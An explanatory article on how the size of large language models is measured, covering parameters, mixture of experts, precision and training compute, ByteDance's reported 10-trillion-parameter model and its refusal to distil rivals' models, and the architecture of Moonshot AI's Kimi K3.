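# ByteDance's reported 10-trillion-parameter model and the very large Chinese AI models of 2026

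## How the size of a language model is counted

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was training a language model with up to 10 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest model any Chinese company had released by then, has 2.8 trillion. Ananya Palyekar, who summarised the story for Reuters, wrote that people often use parameters as a rough measure of scale, "though not necessarily capability".

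### Parameters

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. It turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices, which are large grids of stored numbers called parameters, and passes the result to the next layer. The parameters start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines parameters as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers often call the whole set "weights", although strictly the weights are only the most numerous kind of parameter.

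A model's parameter count can be calculated from the dimensions of its matrices. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an approximate formula for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The number of parameters is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so the formula gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1.47 billion, close to the 1.5 billion that OpenAI advertised. Kimi K3 is nearly 1,900 times as large as that version of GPT-2. Most of the parameters that the formula leaves out are in a look-up table with one row for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

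### Mixture of experts

GPT-2 uses all of its parameters on every piece of text. Engineers call such a model dense, and making it larger increases the computation needed at every step. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google, explains that a network's capacity to absorb information depends on how many parameters it has. But larger models also need more training examples, so if every parameter works on every example, the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of the model's size. The paper proposed a layer made of many separate sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run at a time. This design is called a mixture of experts, or MoE.

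For each piece of text that reaches it, the layer works as follows.

1. A router, itself a small set of trainable parameters, multiplies the incoming list of numbers by its own matrix and produces one score for each expert.
2. The router keeps the highest few scores and discards the others. The number it keeps, usually written k, is fixed in advance.
3. It converts the surviving scores into positive shares that add up to one. Every other expert gets a share of zero.
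4. The chosen experts process the input. The computer skips the rest entirely, and this is where the saving comes from.
5. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its share and adds the results together.

The output for an input x is y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the share the router assigns to that expert.

A layer might have 8 experts of 1 billion parameters each and a router that picks 2 of them for each word. If the router chooses experts 3 and 7 with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is 0.7 times expert 3's output plus 0.3 times expert 7's. The layer stores 8 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion for each word. The next word may go to experts 1 and 3, so all eight must stay available even though six are idle for any given word. Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with a much larger gap between storage and computation.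 It stored 4.3 billion parameters, not counting its word tables, but needed only about 8.9 million multiply-and-add steps per word.

Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects. They are trained together with the router, and any specialisation is a by-product of that training. The router tends to settle on the same few experts, which then train faster and are chosen even more often. Shazeer and colleagues encountered this problem early and countered it by adding a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises. Engineers have since devised other ways to balance the load. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the most common large design as still based on routing each token to the top few of many small experts.

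An MoE model therefore has two sizes: its total parameters, which are all those it stores and the number in headlines, and its active parameters, which are those it uses on any one token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on Moonshot's earlier model, gives 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters (the abstract rounds the latter to 32 billion). The report compares K2 with DeepSeek-V3, from another Chinese developer, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active. K2 has about 55 per cent more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but does about 12 per cent less parameter arithmetic on each token, so ranking the two by total parameters would give the wrong order for computation per token.

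Sparsity is a model's active parameters divided by its total parameters. For K2 it is 3.1 per cent, and a lower percentage means a sparser model. Moonshot's engineers use the word for a different ratio, total experts divided by chosen experts, which for K2 is 384 divided by 8, or 48. On their scale, a higher number means a sparser model.

K2 uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token, or 2.1 per cent, yet 3.1 per cent of its parameters are active. According to its published dimensions, each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, about 44 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold roughly 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The 8 experts that a token uses in each layer add up to 21 billion. Every token also uses one additional "shared" expert in each layer and the attention mechanism, which relates a token to the ones before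 it. These parts hold the other 11 billion or so active parameters. Multiplying a model's total size by the fraction of experts in use therefore understates how many parameters are active.

### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. Many tokens are whole words and others are fragments, so a text has more tokens than words. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Developers also state the amount of training data in tokens. K2, for example, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

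Nearly all of that learning happens in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and is corrected after each batch. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model a usable assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct proof. Post-training changes the values of the parameters but normally not their number, so two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer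 when answering, rather than from larger models alone.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. It can be very cheap; some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because the method needs an existing teacher, developers cannot use it directly to surpass the best models, but it lets a smaller model acquire part of what a larger one learned.

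A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for download, so anyone with the files can count them. Open weights are different from open source because the licence may still restrict what people do with the parameters, and the developer may keep the training data and code private.

### Precision and memory

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. That number is the model's numerical precision. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 different values, while four bits can distinguish only 16. The memory that the parameters occupy is a matter of multiplication:

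bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

One trillion parameters take up 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits each, 2 terabytes at 16 bits, and 4 terabytes at 32 bits. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses 32-bit precision to explain the same rule. The calculation uses the total parameter count, including idle experts, because the router may select any of them for the next token.

Figures in the K2 report can be used to check the rule. During training, Moonshot's engineers stored each parameter in 16 bits, along with a 32-bit running total of the next correction to it. That makes 6 bytes per parameter, or 6.2 terabytes for 1.04 trillion parameters. The K2 report gives "approximately 6 TB", spread over 256 chips. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, so the rule gives only the minimum memory required.

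Low precision saves memory at some risk to accuracy, because rounding every parameter to one of a few values disturbs what the model has learned. Developers can reduce the damage by letting the model adapt to the coarser format during training. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company did this with K3, training it for parameters stored at 4 bits from the fine-tuning stage onwards. It is therefore hard to judge how much hardware a model needs from its parameter count without knowing the precision, since a 1-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up as much memory as a 4-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

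### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple approximation connects it to size and data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

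Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, because at every layer the computer calculates both a correction for the parameters and an error signal for the previous layer. That adds 4 operations, for a total of 6.

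Kaplan and colleagues studied dense models, in which all parameters are active, so they did not have to choose between total and active parameters. In an MoE model, the idle experts do no arithmetic, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. Current work, such as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), defines N as the number of active parameters. The same paper has a separate estimate for reinforcement learning, where the model must first write the text it then learns from. Writing takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, and learning takes the usual 6. If the developer also compares the model with a reference copy, that takes another 2. The total is 8 or 10 operations, compared with 6 in pre-training.

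For K2, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give about 10²⁶, more than thirty times too much. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the European Union's rules, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers may base their estimates on a model's architecture. K2's pre-training used less than a third of that amount, but the mistaken figure would be nearly ten times the threshold, so the error could have legal consequences.

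The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues consider that work minor as long as the model's width exceeds a twelfth of the text length in tokens. K2 easily meets this condition because its width is 7,168 and most of its training used stretches of 4,096 tokens, a twelfth of which is about 341. With stretches of a million tokens, it would not meet the condition, and a developer using standard attention would have to count the comparisons separately.

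The approximation is accurate enough to distinguish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP from one of 10²⁵. To forecast from it how well a model will perform, researchers need a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute.

### Where the figures come from

For the models of 2026, the evidence for the numbers used in these calculations falls into three grades.

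The best figures are those the developer has published. Moonshot has published them for K2 and K3 and also released the weights, so outsiders can check its totals against the files. Readers can't check an announced size this way when the company keeps the model on its own servers. Published figures can also be incomplete. Moonshot's launch post for K3 gave the total of 2.8 trillion parameters and the number of experts, but not the number of active parameters. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave that figure as 104 billion later in July 2026.

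The 10-trillion-parameter figure for ByteDance's model comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, which is weaker evidence. The Financial Times had three such informants, according to a Chinese summary of its story, 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). ByteDance did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Many outlets carried the figure within hours, but articles that repeat the Financial Times add no new evidence.

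The remaining source is outsiders' estimates, which are often the only source for the leading American models because Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose parameter counts. The quality of an estimate depends on its method, which news stories seldom give. K3 is a rare case in which an estimate can be checked. In *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, published before Moonshot released the active parameter count, the education company DeepLearning.AI estimated that count at 50 billion, less than half the true figure. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion, so the estimate probably came from that multiplication, which ignores the parts of the model that are used for every token.

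## ByteDance's reported model of up to 10 trillion parameters

Public information about the size of ByteDance's planned model comes from two news reports published less than a day apart. On the evening of 6 August 2026, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reported that ByteDance was discussing a model of more than 5 trillion parameters. On 7 August, the Financial Times reported that the company was already training one of up to 10 trillion. ByteDance has confirmed neither figure.

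### The LatePost and Financial Times reports

陈 and 高 described an early-stage plan and warned that it might never lead to a released model. They did not say how many sources they had. They reported that Xiang Liang, who heads the Foundation team in Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, would lead the project and work with Shen Ke, who is responsible for Seed's pre-training data for language models. Both are long-serving employees from ByteDance's search, advertising and recommendation teams. Seed was already reassigning duties and resources for the project.

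Three people told the Financial Times that training of the model was at an early stage, according to OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*, a brief that repeats the opening of the newspaper's story. One of them said that the model was in pre-training, which typically takes three to six months, and that fine-tuning and release would follow if all went well. ByteDance would decide the exact size later.

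The two reported sizes are compatible, since a model with 7 trillion parameters would fit both "more than 5 trillion" and "up to 10 trillion". 陈 and 高 also wrote that ByteDance wanted to reach several times the size of its rivals' models in one step. Five trillion parameters would be only 1.8 times K3's total, while 10 trillion would be 3.6 times, so their account fits the upper part of the range better.

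Even the lower figure of 5 trillion parameters would be a big step. Before K3, the largest Chinese models were Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*, a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat. K3 is 1.75 times as large, at 2.8 trillion. A model with 5 trillion parameters would be about 1.8 times as large as K3, and one with 10 trillion would be about 3.6 times as large.

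The reports differ mainly on how far the project had got. LatePost wrote of discussions, and the Financial Times of training. The undecided size suggests that both could be right. Engineers normally fix a model's parameter count before the main training run begins. ByteDance may have planned to enlarge a partly trained model, for example by copying its experts, or Seed may still have been training smaller trial models in August to choose a design. In the second case, one insider could fairly have described the project as training and another as a plan. Nobody has said publicly which explanation is correct.

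Later articles often merged the two reports. 雷峰网's *赌注十万亿* credited the Financial Times with reporting that ByteDance was "discussing" a 10-trillion-parameter model under Xiang and Shen, combining LatePost's wording and names with the Financial Times's number. The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier* changed "up to" 10 trillion to "around" 10 trillion. The two reports very probably concern the same project, but Xiang's name comes from LatePost, which linked him to the plan for more than 5 trillion parameters.

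Reuters could not verify the Financial Times story, and ByteDance had not commented when 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5* (2026) went online late on 7 August. Citing the Financial Times, 智东西 also reported that several Chinese laboratories were training models on the scale of Anthropic's Fable 5, which industry estimates put at about 5 trillion parameters. If so, a ByteDance model at the lower end of its reported range would soon have Chinese rivals of similar size.

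### Why ByteDance chose a jump in size

ByteDance's Seed team develops the models behind Doubao, a chatbot with more than 200 million daily users. For years people in the industry considered Seed one of China's most promising AI teams, but in 2026 doubts began to spread. In mid-February the team released Seed 2.0, the key language model of Wu Yonghui's time as its head. Colleagues praised the model for handling the surge in consumer use over the Spring Festival holiday, but it attracted little attention in the market. At almost the same time, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5. 陈 and 高 write that the market saw it as the first Chinese model to match Anthropic's Opus series. In July several outside evaluations placed Kimi K3 close to the best closed models from abroad.

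Coding was ByteDance's main weakness. Early in 2026 Anthropic won over programmers and business customers with models that wrote software well, and the large Chinese companies realised they had missed the opportunity. GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were clearly ahead of Seed in coding. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, personally recruited Guo Daya, a core researcher at DeepSeek, and the company put all its coding research under Guo. On 6 August the chief executive, Liang Rubo, told a company-wide meeting that Doubao's model did not stand out at coding, according to a Caixin report summarised by 智东西. 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes Liang as admitting that the gap between ByteDance's language models and the leading foreign ones had widened somewhat.

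The weakness also affected revenue. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, has about half the Chinese market for API access to AI models. Its revenue was about 15 billion yuan in 2025, and its internal target for 2026 was more than 40 billion. People close to the business told 陈 and 高 that over half of the tokens it processed came from Seed's video and image generators, Seedance and Seedream, and only a small share from language models. In the second quarter, the boom in short online dramas levelled off, and demand for generated video slowed with it. Total use rose from 120 trillion tokens a day in March to 180 trillion in June, but the company had planned for 250 to 300 trillion.

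Video was therefore the immediate cause of that shortfall. ByteDance's language models were too weak to make up the difference, while competitors were earning money from coding. Zhipu's annual recurring revenue had passed $1 billion, and Moonshot's had passed $300 million.

Several ByteDance employees told 陈 and 高 that many Seed teams had spent the first half of the year reconsidering their approach, and that this was one reason for the discussions about a larger model. Seed would try to take the lead by moving in one step to a model several times the size of its competitors' models, rather than keep chasing them at existing sizes. A person close to Seed said the plan was "like a gamble".

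### Seedance 2.0 as a precedent

ByteDance had already taken a similar risk with its video model, Seedance 2.0, and succeeded. In 2025 most developers of video models believed that further pre-training of the standard design, the diffusion transformer, would bring little improvement, and they moved their effort to post-training. Kuaishou, a rival short-video company, began training a larger version of its Kling model but stopped partway. Seed's video team instead put more money and computing power into pre-training, then spent almost a year refining the result. Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 with 200 billion parameters. 陈 and 高 call it the first video generator to use a mixture of experts throughout, and they report that it was quickly recognized as the best in the world.

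One ByteDance employee concluded that users move to whichever product is most capable, so a company that takes first place at the right moment can win the market quickly and need not worry much about its ranking before then.

The comparison has limits, several of which 陈 and 高 point out themselves. Seedance's core algorithm team had just over ten people, and video models place lighter demands on the chips that run them. A very large language model needs much more varied data, far more demanding systems engineering and close cooperation between departments. Ten trillion parameters is also 50 times Seedance 2.0's total, so the earlier project did not test Seed's methods at close to that scale. Kuaishou's abandoned attempt also shows that the same bet on size could fail in the same field at about the same time.

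ByteDance's usual way of working may not suit the task either. It enters a market with several teams at once and backs whichever succeeds, an approach it calls *dali chu qiji*, roughly "great force works miracles". In 2012, its first year, it released 13 apps, of which the news app Toutiao and the joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi won large audiences, and it later pursued short video with three apps in parallel. A single huge training run leaves little room for competing teams. Senior managers have been pushing Seed to end internal races and concentrate its resources on one direction, so the language model depends on a kind of cooperation that ByteDance's earlier successes did not require.

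### The refusal to distil

Seed's researchers had also proposed distillation as a cheaper way to catch up, but ByteDance's management rejected it several times. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises the fullest account, which the technology journalist Luo Yihang wrote for the Chinese outlet Guixinren from anonymous sources familiar with the discussions.

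According to Luo, the restrictions date from 2023, when some engineers used text from OpenAI's GPT in research on a small model. In April of that year, ByteDance introduced checks on the use of GPT, and the model team barred GPT's output from its training data. The company later sampled its models' answers and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether its data labelers had been secretly using GPT.

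Seed then debated the question at least three times.

- After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, some researchers wanted to add answers from leading American models to Seed's training data. They meant this as a supplement to Seed's own pre-training.
- Around the end of 2025, American laboratories began using Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a large scale. US export rules keep these chips from Chinese companies, and support for distillation grew inside Seed as a way to make up for weaker hardware.
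- After Kimi K3 appeared, researchers suggested a compromise. Seed would distil only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without breaching an American company's terms of service.

Zhang rejected the compromise too. In late July Zhang addressed a meeting of all Seed staff, a rare appearance for the founder, who stepped down as chief executive in 2021. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, a Reuters story, quotes Zhang as calling for "long-termism and delayed gratification" rather than short-lived leaderboard positions. 陈 and 高 report that Zhang told staff distillation would essentially copy what Anthropic's Claude could already do, so Seed could get ever closer to Claude but was unlikely to overtake it. Zhang accepted that Seed's models might trail the industry for a time, and described coding as important but only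 one of several opportunities.

The ban is narrower than some headlines implied. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) noted that the original report of the meeting did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. According to Luo, Seed's researchers may still train one ByteDance model on the outputs of another. They may not use a competitor's model as the teacher, and after the July meeting Seed specified in writing that this includes open-weight models such as K3.

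Reporters disagree about the motive. The Information, the American outlet that first reported the meeting, cited people close to ByteDance who said one reason was its troubled history with the US government over TikTok. Luo's sources said TikTok's weight in the decision was "almost zero". Liang Rubo also denied that outside pressure explained the policy, according to 钛媒体. The 2023 checks support Luo's account, because they came well before American officials and companies turned distillation into a political dispute. But they do not show why Zhang refused again in 2026, when avoiding that dispute had become an obvious advantage.

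### Zhu Wenjia's case for a larger model

On 3 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager responsible for post-training, spoke at a prize ceremony for young researchers, and Seed published the speech on its official account. According to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), this was the first time a Seed manager had systematically explained Seed's technical thinking to outsiders.

Zhu acknowledged that distillation would be the easiest choice for a company that wanted a strong model within months, but gave two reasons against it. One was that the method will lose its value, because future models may reason more in "latent space", using internal lists of numbers instead of readable text, which would leave competitors less useful reasoning to copy.

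Zhu gave more weight to the effect on research. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) explains that if a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, its model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell how good its pre-training was. If Seed compared two pre-training methods, one better than the other, both versions might perform almost equally well after heavy training on a stronger model's answers, and Seed would not learn which method to use on a larger model. Choosing the worse method would cost more the larger the next run is.

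The argument is plausible but does not rule out distillation. A laboratory can measure a model's prediction error before post-training starts, and Zhu cited this measure as a sign of Seed's progress. The laboratory could also keep a second version free of distilled data for comparison. But low prediction error does not guarantee a useful assistant, and a company also learns much about its pre-training from how the finished model behaves, evidence that distilled data would obscure.

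雷峰网's other arguments for ByteDance's policy are weaker. One relies on a 2024 study in *Nature*, which found that models lose rare information when each generation trains on text from the one before. A company that learns once from a stronger model is not in that situation. Zhu also told the audience that synthetic text may make up half or more of the leading laboratories' pre-training data, and they would be unlikely to use so much if it necessarily ruined models. 雷峰网 also warns that a company that distils inherits the teacher's vocabulary of tokens, but the company can avoid this by taking the teacher's answers as ordinary text and dividing them into its own tokens.

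Zhu separately argued that a larger base model (the model after pre-training) learns better and can pick up valuable information that appears only sparsely in the training data. Small models may do well at everyday tasks, Zhu said, but they reach a limit on unusual ones. The reasoning is that a pattern that occurs only a few times in trillions of tokens barely affects the average error, so a model with little capacity uses it on common patterns first. Zhu described scaling up as necessary to reach the limits of machine intelligence, but added that larger models are worthwhile only with much more high-quality data. ByteDance had therefore not invested in any other company that builds general-purpose models, to keep its computing power and data for one effort.

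### The risk of falling behind

Zhu said that ByteDance was not at the front of the AI race and that the gap with the leading laboratories was still considerable. 邓 and 张 report that Zhu also conceded that a company which insists on its own research may end up in a very passive position, or suffer badly, if it falls behind or fails to lead.

ByteDance's refusal to distil may already be holding back its models. Employees told 雷峰网 that people inside the company see it as one reason its language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories. That is an opinion about the cause, and insiders who argued for distillation and lost have a motive to hold it. Seed was also late to concentrate on coding, which would have hurt its standing with or without distillation.

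钛媒体 argues that the plan could be bad for the business even if ByteDance is right about the technology, because competitors are winning users who will be hard to win back while Seed prepares its model. It cites complaints after Doubao introduced paid subscriptions in May 2026, at 68 to 500 yuan. But one of the users it quotes proposes alternating between Kimi and Zhipu's model, depending on which is free. Someone who switches that easily could also return to Doubao if it became the best, as the employee who cited Seedance expected. ByteDance is furthest behind with business customers, who may be harder to win back once they have built their software around a competitor's models.

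The commentary also objects that a model of this size could cost enormous sums and still disappoint if the data and training methods are not good enough. It reports rumours that Fu Yue, the former head of ByteDance's AI data and safety department, left just as the company needed far more training data. No one has confirmed any effect on the project, but Zhu also says that a larger model needs much more good data.

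ByteDance's refusal to distil and its plan for a 10-trillion-parameter model are less closely tied than 钛媒体 suggests when it presents the model as the alternative to distillation. The Seed researchers who favoured distillation wanted to keep the company's own pre-training, and a company could both distil and build a very large model. Refusing to distil made Seed's position harder and a bold plan more attractive as a result, but it did not determine the number of parameters.

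### The reorganisation and the timetable

ByteDance reorganised Seed in August. The foundation-model team gained four top-level departments, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026): Pretrain Data, Horizon RL, Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat. The "Work" department covers business uses and agents, and "Chat" covers conversation for consumers. A separate department for pre-training data would suit a much larger model, and it fits the report that Seed was reorganising its teams for the project. But two of the four new departments handle post-training for products, so the large model can't have been the only reason for the changes. TechNode noted on 20 August that ByteDance had not officially announced the model as a product.

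钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a commentary of 19 November, reports the departure of Zhou Chang and the promotion of Zeng Yan, who led pre-training for Seedance. Its headline calls a new paper by Zeng ByteDance's "10 trillion" roadmap, but that is the commentator's interpretation. Zeng's promotion does give more influence to someone who worked on Seedance, the precedent that the company's optimists cite.

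A rough estimate from the Financial Times's timetable puts the model's release between early December 2026 and early May 2027. This assumes that pre-training began around the start of August and takes the usual three to six months, ending between early November 2026 and early February 2027, and that post-training takes another one to three months. No source has said how long ByteDance expects post-training to take. The three to six months cover only pre-training, though 钛媒体 treated them as the wait until release. They are also a typical duration rather than a schedule for this model, and an unusually large run on limited hardware could well take longer. If Seed was still testing designs in August, all of these dates would be later.

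By early December 2026 ByteDance had not announced the model, and there was no confirmed news that the training run had finished, changed size or stopped. This is consistent with the timetable, which allows pre-training to continue into February. The company's ordinary releases had also slowed. According to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿*, ByteDance had released no major new version of its main language model since Doubao 2.1 in late June, apart from an upgrade to the Pro version in September. Doubao 2.2, planned for August, was more than three months late. ByteDance may have moved people and chips to the larger model, or Doubao 2.2 may have run into separate problems.

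Zhu's speech is the closest thing to an official statement on the project. Zhu says in the published text that Seed wants its next-generation base model to have more parameters, and that the pre-training error of its internal models fell fairly quickly during 2026. The summary by 邓 and 张 describes the next model as "significantly" larger, but that word is missing from the corresponding sentence in the published text. Zhu gave no parameter count or release date and did not identify the internal models. The speech confirms that ByteDance intends to build a larger model, but not that it will have 10 trillion parameters.

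## Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters

Moonshot AI has described Kimi K3 in detail, whereas ByteDance has published no specification for its planned model. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, launched K3 on 16 July 2026. The model's weights and configuration files were public by 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). A 47-page technical report followed on 27 July.

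Tim Rots, a programmer outside Moonshot, rebuilt the design in code from the report's description. Rots's version of *Kimi K3* has 2.778 trillion total and 104.108 billion active parameters, within 0.1 per cent of Moonshot's figures of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion.

The Kimi K3 technical report opens by arguing for larger models, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. Developers can spend computing power on larger models and more data, or on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Over the previous two years, developers of open models had advanced quickly in reinforcement learning and reasoning, while most of their models stayed near 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot's engineers argue that if everyone applies better post-training to base models of similar size, open models will become much alike and the best closed models will pull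 further ahead. DeepSeek had instead focused on processing long texts with less computing power in V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 compared

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, a year before K3.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion | 2.7 times |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion | 3.2 times |
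| Active share of total | 3.1% | 3.7% | higher |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 | 2.3 times |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 16 | 2 times |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| Layers with experts | 60 | 92 | 1.5 times |
| Width of the model | 7,168 | 7,168 | none |
| Width at which routed experts work | 7,168 | 3,584 | half |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 | 1.5 times |
| Context window (longest text, in tokens) | 128 thousand | 1 million | 8 times |
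| Input | text | text and images | images added |

K3 is sparser than K2 by Moonshot's ratio of total to chosen experts, at 56 against 48, yet a larger share of its parameters is active. The dimensions on Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* show why. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. Together the routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, 98 per cent of the model, but the 16 that a token uses in each layer add up to only 49 billion. The other 56 billion or so active parameters are in the attention mechanism, the shared experts and other parts that run for every token. Those parts came to about 11 billion parameters in K2, so they grew about fivefold, proportionally more than the routed experts did.

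### Stable LatentMoE

K3 is so large that its experts are spread over many chips. Each time the router picks an expert, the system sends the token's list of numbers to that expert's chip. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that this traffic grows in proportion to the number of experts picked. K3 picks twice as many as K2, so its engineers compensated by halving the length of the list sent to each expert. "Latent" refers to this compressed list.

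1. The router scores all 896 experts using the full list of 7,168 numbers and picks 16.
2. A matrix compresses the list to 3,584 numbers.
3. The 16 experts process the compressed list, and the layer adds up their results in the proportions set by the router.
4. The layer rescales the sum to a standard overall size, and another matrix expands it back to 7,168 numbers.
5. The two shared experts process the original, uncompressed list, and the layer adds their output to the result.

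For each token in each layer, K3 sends its routed experts sixteen lists of 3,584 numbers, while K2 sends eight lists of 7,168, so both send 57,344 numbers in total.

Compression and expansion add more matrix multiplications in a row, and numbers that grow a little at each one can become too large for low-precision arithmetic. The rescaling in step 4 guards against this, and so does a change inside the experts. Each expert multiplies two intermediate lists together, number by number, and in the usual design neither list has an upper limit. K3 uses a function that treats small values much as the usual design does but levels off for large ones, capping one list at 4 and the other at 25. According to the newsletter ArXivIQ's account of *Kimi K3*, no product can therefore exceed 100.

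### Quantile Balancing

With 896 experts, it is harder to keep the router from overusing a few of them. The older remedy, a penalty for uneven use, is difficult to tune at this scale and can make the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 gave each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router chooses, and lowered it by a fixed step if the expert was overused or raised it by the same step if it was underused. Fixed steps lag behind when the load changes quickly, so Quantile Balancing calculates how large each change to the bias should be.

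In a batch of 56,000 tokens, for example, each token goes to 16 of the 896 experts, so an even split gives each expert 56,000 × 16 ÷ 896 = 1,000 tokens.

1. For each token, the system finds the cutoff, the score an expert must beat to be among the 16 chosen.
2. For each expert, it subtracts the cutoff from the expert's score on every token. A positive margin means that the token goes to that expert.
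3. It finds the margin that exactly 1,000 of the 56,000 tokens exceed. In statistics this is a quantile, hence the name.
4. It shifts the expert's bias by that amount in the opposite direction. If the margin is −0.02, too few tokens are choosing the expert, and raising its scores by 0.02 would bring in exactly 1,000. If the margin is +0.03, the expert is overloaded and its scores go down by 0.03.

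One adjustment does not produce a perfect balance, because all the biases change together and this moves the cutoffs too. The system repeats the calculation throughout training, then freezes the biases when the model goes into use. Sorting millions of margins across thousands of chips would be slow, so each chip only counts how many margins fall into each of 1,000 narrow ranges, and the system adds up the counts.

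A single batch can still overload some chips, and the others then have to wait for the slowest. Moonshot's software for distributing the experts, MoonEP, copies busy experts into spare slots on other chips so that every chip handles the same number of tokens. The technical report contains a proof that a limited number of spare slots is always enough. Rots tested the bound on 200 randomly generated uneven loads, including one in which every token went to the same place, and it held each time. The test only planned the assignments and did not move data between real chips.

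### Per-Head Muon

Moonshot trained K2 with an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns the corrections calculated during training into changes to the parameters. For each matrix of parameters, Muon accumulates the corrections in a matrix of the same shape. A few strong patterns in that matrix would normally dominate the update, so Muon evens out the strengths of all the patterns, and the model also learns from the weaker ones.

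Muon made K2 learn efficiently, but it also tended to make attention scores explode. Attention uses many "heads", each of which compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of its own two matrices to get a score. Moonshot shrank both of a head's matrices whenever its highest score passed a limit, as jianyuh describes in *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). If the limit is 100 and a score reaches 400, halving both matrices quarters the score to 100. *Kimi K2* reports that, with this correction, the model got through pre-training without a sudden jump in its error.

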